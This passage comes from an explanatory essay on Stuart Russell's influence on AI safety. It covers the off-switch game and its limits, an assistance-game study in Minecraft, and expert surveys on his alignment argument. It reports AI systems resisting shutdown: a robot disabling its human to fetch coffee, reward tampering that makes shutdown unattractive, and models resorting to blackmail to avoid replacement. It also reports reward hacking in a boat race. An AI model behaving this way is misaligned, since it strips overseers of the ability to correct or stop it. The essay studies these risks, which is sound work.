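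Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human will block the action whenever it is bad. If the human makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4. The robot should wait in both cases.

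A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 does a different sum:

| Robot's belief | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for someone who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −10 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

The robot that is certain gains nothing by consulting even a perfect judge and loses 2 by consulting a fallible one, so it ignores the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never the worse choice, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also proved that a robot that is certain should wait only if the human is perfectly rational.

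Ignoring the human is sometimes correct. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

This is a problem when the robot is certain and wrong. If the action is really worth −10, the robot still calculates 10 for acting and 8 for waiting, so it ignores the human in the situation the off switch is for. This can happen even when the robot isn't completely certain. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot stops waiting once it is more confident than the human is reliable, so 81% confidence is enough if the human is right 80% of the time.

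Carey (2017) made this objection early, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. An off switch is a last resort for when something has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the programmers having specified the machine's initial beliefs correctly. Carey wanted a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify and that would work even if they had made large mistakes elsewhere. The machine would also need an incentive to keep the module. Carey thought such a system could probably still be an assistance game, so the objection is only to relying on uncertainty alone.

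CHAI accepts the point. In his 2020 report, Russell wrote that the off-switch game does not fully solve the problem, because a machine that wrongly believes it has perfect knowledge of human preferences "can still resist shutdown". He claimed only that the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem and made it easier to see which assumptions matter.

Later work has mostly spelled out those assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the calculation to other beliefs and other kinds of human error. *Human Control* (2023) proved that a machine playing an assistance game will accept shutdown under certain conditions, including that the human never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and that the machine knows what the human has observed. These conditions are hard to meet when the machine may see far more, or far less, than its user.

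*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a conclusion closer to Russell's. When the human is fallible, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, so engineers should not use learning methods that ignore uncertainty. But uncertainty alone is not enough, and the paper leaves open how to choose the machine's initial beliefs.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports Russell's criticism of the standard model more than his solution. It considers a machine that only maximizes expected reward and can tamper with its own reward signal. The machine has no reason to choose shutdown, because it would then receive 0 reward forever, while tampering gives it more than twice the best ordinary reward at every step.

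The off-switch game still doesn't tell engineers how to keep a machine unsure enough as it learns.

### A test in Minecraft

For years, assistance games were too hard to solve outside toy problems. Earlier studies used small grids with fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, tried a much larger problem, their own version of the video game Minecraft in which a person builds a house from blocks and an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players score +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

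They first tried training the assistant with a simulated human using PPO, a popular reinforcement learning method. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best variant built only 7% of the house.

The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and the assistant uses those predictions to compare sequences of moves. The assistant built 27% of the house, and the simulated human needed 158 building actions instead of the 200 it needed when working alone.

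The choice of simulated human also affected the results. Simulated humans that played to maximize reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Those that only imitated recordings of real players built too slowly. The researchers got the best results by combining imitation with planning, using recordings of five people.

They then tested the assistant with real players. Each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human, and with an assistant that had learned by imitation, much as chatbots do in an early stage of training. Participants rated the expert's helpfulness 4.0 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the imitation-trained assistant's 1.7. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They also liked how it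 learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work on a problem with a huge number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence that they beat the methods companies use, because the researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to this game. Success is also unusually easy to measure in Minecraft, where the program can count exactly how many blocks are wrong. Nobody has such a count for what a person wants from a conversation.

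### How far the terms have spread

A small number of researchers still actively study assistance games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses them to study machines that serve people who cannot always rank their options. But Laidlaw and colleagues themselves called assistance games "poorly studied" as a way to train AI assistants and called RLHF the dominant method. They left language models to future work, suggesting that one model could play a user with a hidden task while another judged whether the assistant had completed it. There is little sign that leading AI companies train their main models this way.

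The same companies use "alignment" constantly. OpenAI runs alignment tests and can cancel a release because of the results, and Shah's job at Google DeepMind covers both safety and alignment. RLHF shares one of Russell's principles, since it learns what people want from their choices, but it leaves out the lasting uncertainty about what people want, which Russell considers essential.

"Alignment" is Russell's most successful term and the one that depends least on his own theory. It spread with MIRI's help, probably because it names a problem without committing anyone to a solution. A researcher can work on alignment and think that assistance games are a dead end. Talking about the "standard model", by contrast, more or less requires accepting Russell's view of what is wrong with AI, and using an assistance game requires solving some very hard mathematics.

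## Whether Russell's standing made AI safety respectable

Russell may also have changed AI safety by lending it his reputation. On this view, AI researchers avoided the subject because it sounded like science fiction, and grew more comfortable with it once the co-author of their textbook took it seriously. This is plausible, but harder to check than a grant or a job, because many other things also encouraged researchers to take the subject seriously.

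### Before 2015

Alan Turing raised the worry about losing control of machines in 1951, and Norbert Wiener raised it again in 1960. For decades afterwards, most AI researchers left it to philosophers, novelists and a few small nonprofits such as MIRI. In 2009 a panel of researchers convened by AAAI reported general skepticism about a large-scale loss of control, though it recommended more research.

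Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled AI experts in 2012 and 2013. They seem to have expected some to dismiss the poll, since their invitation urged people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But according to Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, the group drawn from the top 100 AI researchers gave on average an 8% chance that human-level AI would end in an existential catastrophe. People who thought the poll was silly may not have answered it, but if the figure is even roughly right, some leading researchers already thought AI could be very dangerous and had little professional reason to say so.

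### The Puerto Rico meeting and the open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. Russell co-chaired it and the follow-up meetings in 2017 and 2019. The institute also published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning.

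A longer list of research topics that came with the letter became an article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, in AAAI's own magazine. The article begins with the "unprecedented benefits" that AI could bring and then mentions avoiding pitfalls, which made the proposal easy to support. LeCun signed the letter and later became one of the best-known critics of Russell's position, so a signature meant only that someone thought safety was reasonable to study.

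Russell wasn't the only reason people were paying attention. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk had both issued warnings, and Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants soon after the meeting. But a skeptical AI researcher could dismiss all three as outsiders, which was harder to do with Russell. Other insiders were worried too, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had been worried for years, but few were as senior in academic AI.

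### Legitimacy as a written goal

CHAI set out to make AI safety respectable. Its 2020 report lists "legitimacy building" as one of four goals for its work with other AI researchers. Russell and the center's staff reasoned that if CHAI's members said openly in papers and talks that they wanted to reduce serious risks from AI, others would find it easier to publish on the subject and apply for funding.

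They also sent most of their papers to the most selective general conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, because they did not want their approach confined to "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". CHAI's students organized events at the same conferences. Hadfield-Menell ran workshops on reliable machine learning at NeurIPS in 2016 and ICML in 2017, then one called Aligned AI at NeurIPS in 2018. Gleave helped organize a social event on the subject in 2019.

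According to the report, the center believes these papers helped make AI safety "a respectable field within mainstream AI". The publication record gives this some support. In a paper for a 2015 AAAI workshop, Nate Soares of MIRI and his colleagues defined the problem of machines that resist shutdown. Two years later, CHAI's paper on the off-switch game, which addresses the same problem, appeared at IJCAI, a major general AI conference. Critch began his proof about cooperating programs at MIRI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it after he moved to CHAI.

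In both cases, a concern from outside the mainstream reached a mainstream venue. Russell's name may have helped, but so did the mathematics. The off-switch game turned a broad worry into something people could calculate, and Critch's result had been hard to formalize well enough for peer review. A reviewer can also accept a theorem about off switches without worrying that machines will resist shutdown.

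### What other scientists said

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning under uncertainty, is the clearest case of a scientist Russell persuaded. Pearl wrote that *Human Compatible* "made me a convert" to Russell's concerns about controlling superintelligent machines. He also gave Russell's standing as a reason to listen to him: "Unlike outside alarmists and futurists, Russell is a leading authority on AI." This fits the claim that Russell's standing made AI safety respectable, and it comes from someone whose own standing in AI is at least as high.

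Russell's report quotes two more Turing Award winners. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University wrote that Russell's idea had "opened up a new research direction in AI", and Bengio called the book "essential reading if you care about our future". Unlike Pearl, neither describes a change of mind. Publishers collect endorsements like these from sympathetic readers, so they are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

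Bengio said in 2023 that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, had convinced him that human-level AI could be much closer than he had thought. So he could praise Russell's argument in 2019 without treating the danger as urgent. Russell may have prepared him to take the risk seriously, but by Bengio's own account, ChatGPT changed his mind.

### What AI researchers think of Russell's argument

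The best numbers come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences. When the group began, it could not tell whether the researchers voicing concern were "a loud minority or the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) therefore asked respondents about an argument from Russell's 2014 comment for Edge.

The survey quoted Russell's warning about capable machines with the wrong goals, and his claim that any such machine will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. It also quoted his comparison with King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

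The researchers then answered the question "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" and said how valuable it was to work on the problem today compared with other problems in AI. AI Impacts repeated both questions, with the same text, in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The 2016 percentages below are from Slate Star Codex.

| Is it an important problem? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
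|---|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Yes, moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Yes, very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |

| Value of working on it today | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less than other problems | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Less | 41% | 30% | 22% |
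| The same | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| More | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Much more | 1% | 8% | 9% |

The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, with response rates of about 22%, 17% and 15%. Only some respondents received the questions about Russell's argument. In 2023, 1,322 people answered the one about importance and 1,321 the one about value.

In 2016, 70% of respondents thought Russell's argument identified a problem that was at least moderately important, so his concern already had wide support in principle. But only 8% thought the problem was more valuable to work on than others. A 2017 Slate Star Codex post suggested that some researchers accepted the argument but balked at acting on it: "That would be a lot of work and make me look really weird!" If so, a lack of respectability was holding them back. By 2023, the share who thought the problem was more valuable to work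 on than others had risen to 31%.

The share who called the problem very important, or among the most important in the field, rose from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022, then fell to 54%. The samples for the first two years were probably small, since a related question about safety research had 167 answers in 2016 and 263 in 2022. With samples of that size, the 19-point rise is much too big to be chance, but the later 4-point drop could easily be.

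In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found no sign that participation bias had distorted the results much. They had described the topic vaguely in the invitations and, in 2023, paid people $50 to take part. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so the sample was not full of activists. Open Philanthropy, which also funds CHAI, helped pay for the research. The paper came out in October 2025 but has no survey data later than 2023.

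These figures measure opinion of the argument but can't show what Russell's name added, because every respondent saw it. The question opens by attributing its summary of the argument to him. Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups different wordings of several other questions. If they had left Russell's name out of this one for half the respondents, the difference in answers would have shown how much the name mattered in the survey. That comparison still wouldn't have counted people who took the argument seriously because they had read his book years before.

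The respondents also changed between surveys. The field grew quickly between 2016 and 2022, so newcomers may account for some of the rise. In 2023, 48% of researchers with at least 20 years in their field put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI at 5% or higher, compared with 58% of all respondents.

Russell's wording may have helped as much as his reputation. Slate Star Codex described his version as the standard argument of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, put in a "very normal-sounding and non-threatening way". In 2023, 86% of the AI researchers asked about Russell's version thought it pointed to a problem that was at least moderately important. But 55% of those asked another question thought people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many AI researchers seem to accept Russell's version of the worry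 while thinking the public worries for the wrong reasons.

### Interviews with AI researchers

Vael Gates, a CHAI alum now at FAR.AI, interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022 and found them fairly evenly split on whether the argument for an alignment problem was valid. A common objection was that researchers would solve such problems in the normal course of AI development. Twenty-two percent thought humanity would never build AGI, most often because they could not see how current methods would lead to it.

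The interviews can be reconciled with the survey later that year, in which 82% called the problem at least moderately important. Ticking "moderately important" takes a few seconds, whereas an interviewee has to discuss the argument and defend a view of it. Someone can also believe both that a problem is important and that engineers will fix it as they go. In the 2022 survey, 40% thought the problem was less valuable to work on than others. The interviews are a reason not to read the survey as broad agreement with Russell.

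### The critics

Some prominent researchers rejected the argument regardless of who made it. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016. He had asked fellows of AAAI when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, two-thirds said in more than 25 years and a quarter said never. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered that the case for concern had never depended on superintelligence being close. Their reply holds up well, since Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about timing.

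LeCun raised a more fundamental objection in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution made them that way, and that a machine would have no such drives unless someone built them in. Russell replied on Facebook with the example of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, but the robot can first press a button that disables the person. The best strategy for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no survival instinct.

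LeCun answered that nobody sensible would build a powerful machine without adding safeguards to its objective. Russell replies in *Human Compatible* that people have tried for centuries to write tax laws without loopholes and still fail. LeCun is right that the coffee robot is badly designed. But that toy example cannot settle their disagreement, which is about whether engineers can reliably do better when the machine is cleverer than they are.

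In the *New York Times* in 2019, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to the idea that a machine could be superintelligent yet lack the common sense to see that it is doing something terrible. She doubts that intelligence can be separated from goals and values. In his book, Russell had already answered a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks by arguing that a machine can understand that it is harming people and carry on if its objective gives it no reason to stop. This answers the charge that the idea is incoherent, but Mitchell could still be right that real machines will acquire common sense and decent goals together.

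Russell's standing probably helped him get a hearing in these exchanges. LeCun, one of the most influential people in AI, argued with him in public about a robot and an off switch. But Russell didn't change LeCun's mind or Mitchell's.

### Other explanations

ChatGPT, the most obvious rival explanation for the wider acceptance of AI safety, certainly brought the subject to the public and to governments. But it can't explain the change in the survey between 2016 and 2022, because AI Impacts stopped collecting responses on 3 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT came out. The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority also rose before ChatGPT, from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, and was 70% in 2023.

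Faster progress in AI is a better candidate explanation, though the survey only partly supports it. In 2016, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In 2022 that date was 2060, but because six years had passed, human-level AI did seem nearer. By 2023 the date had moved 13 years closer, according to Grace and colleagues, while opinion of Russell's argument barely changed. If expected dates were the main influence, opinion should have shifted more in 2023.

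AI researchers had also begun to see the problem in their own work. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead scored more points by driving in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly. This illustrated Russell's argument, and no one had to trust his reputation to see it. Recent models provide stronger examples. In tests that Anthropic reported in 2025, models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced, and OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that failures of this general kind now affect which products companies release. These later cases may have persuaded many people since 2023, but they came too late to affect the surveys.

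Between 2016 and 2022, Russell also built support by founding CHAI, publishing *Human Compatible* and revising the textbook. OpenAI and DeepMind were hiring safety researchers in the same years, which gave people another reason to consider the subject a normal career. The timing is consistent with Russell's influence, but it doesn't separate his effect from that of the hiring.

Russell's share of the credit for making AI safety respectable is probably smaller after 2022. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and began warning about the dangers of AI, and Bengio gave similar warnings. Both had helped invent the methods behind ChatGPT, so their warnings carried at least as much weight with machine learning researchers as Russell's. Their warnings were also more surprising, because Russell had been saying similar things for nine years.

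The open letters of 2023 are harder to treat as independent of Russell. He signed the March letter calling for a pause. The May statement, which compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, came from the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, is listed as a CHAI alumnus. Hinton and Bengio signed that statement too, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By then, AI researchers worried about these risks could point to many respected people besides Russell who shared their concern.
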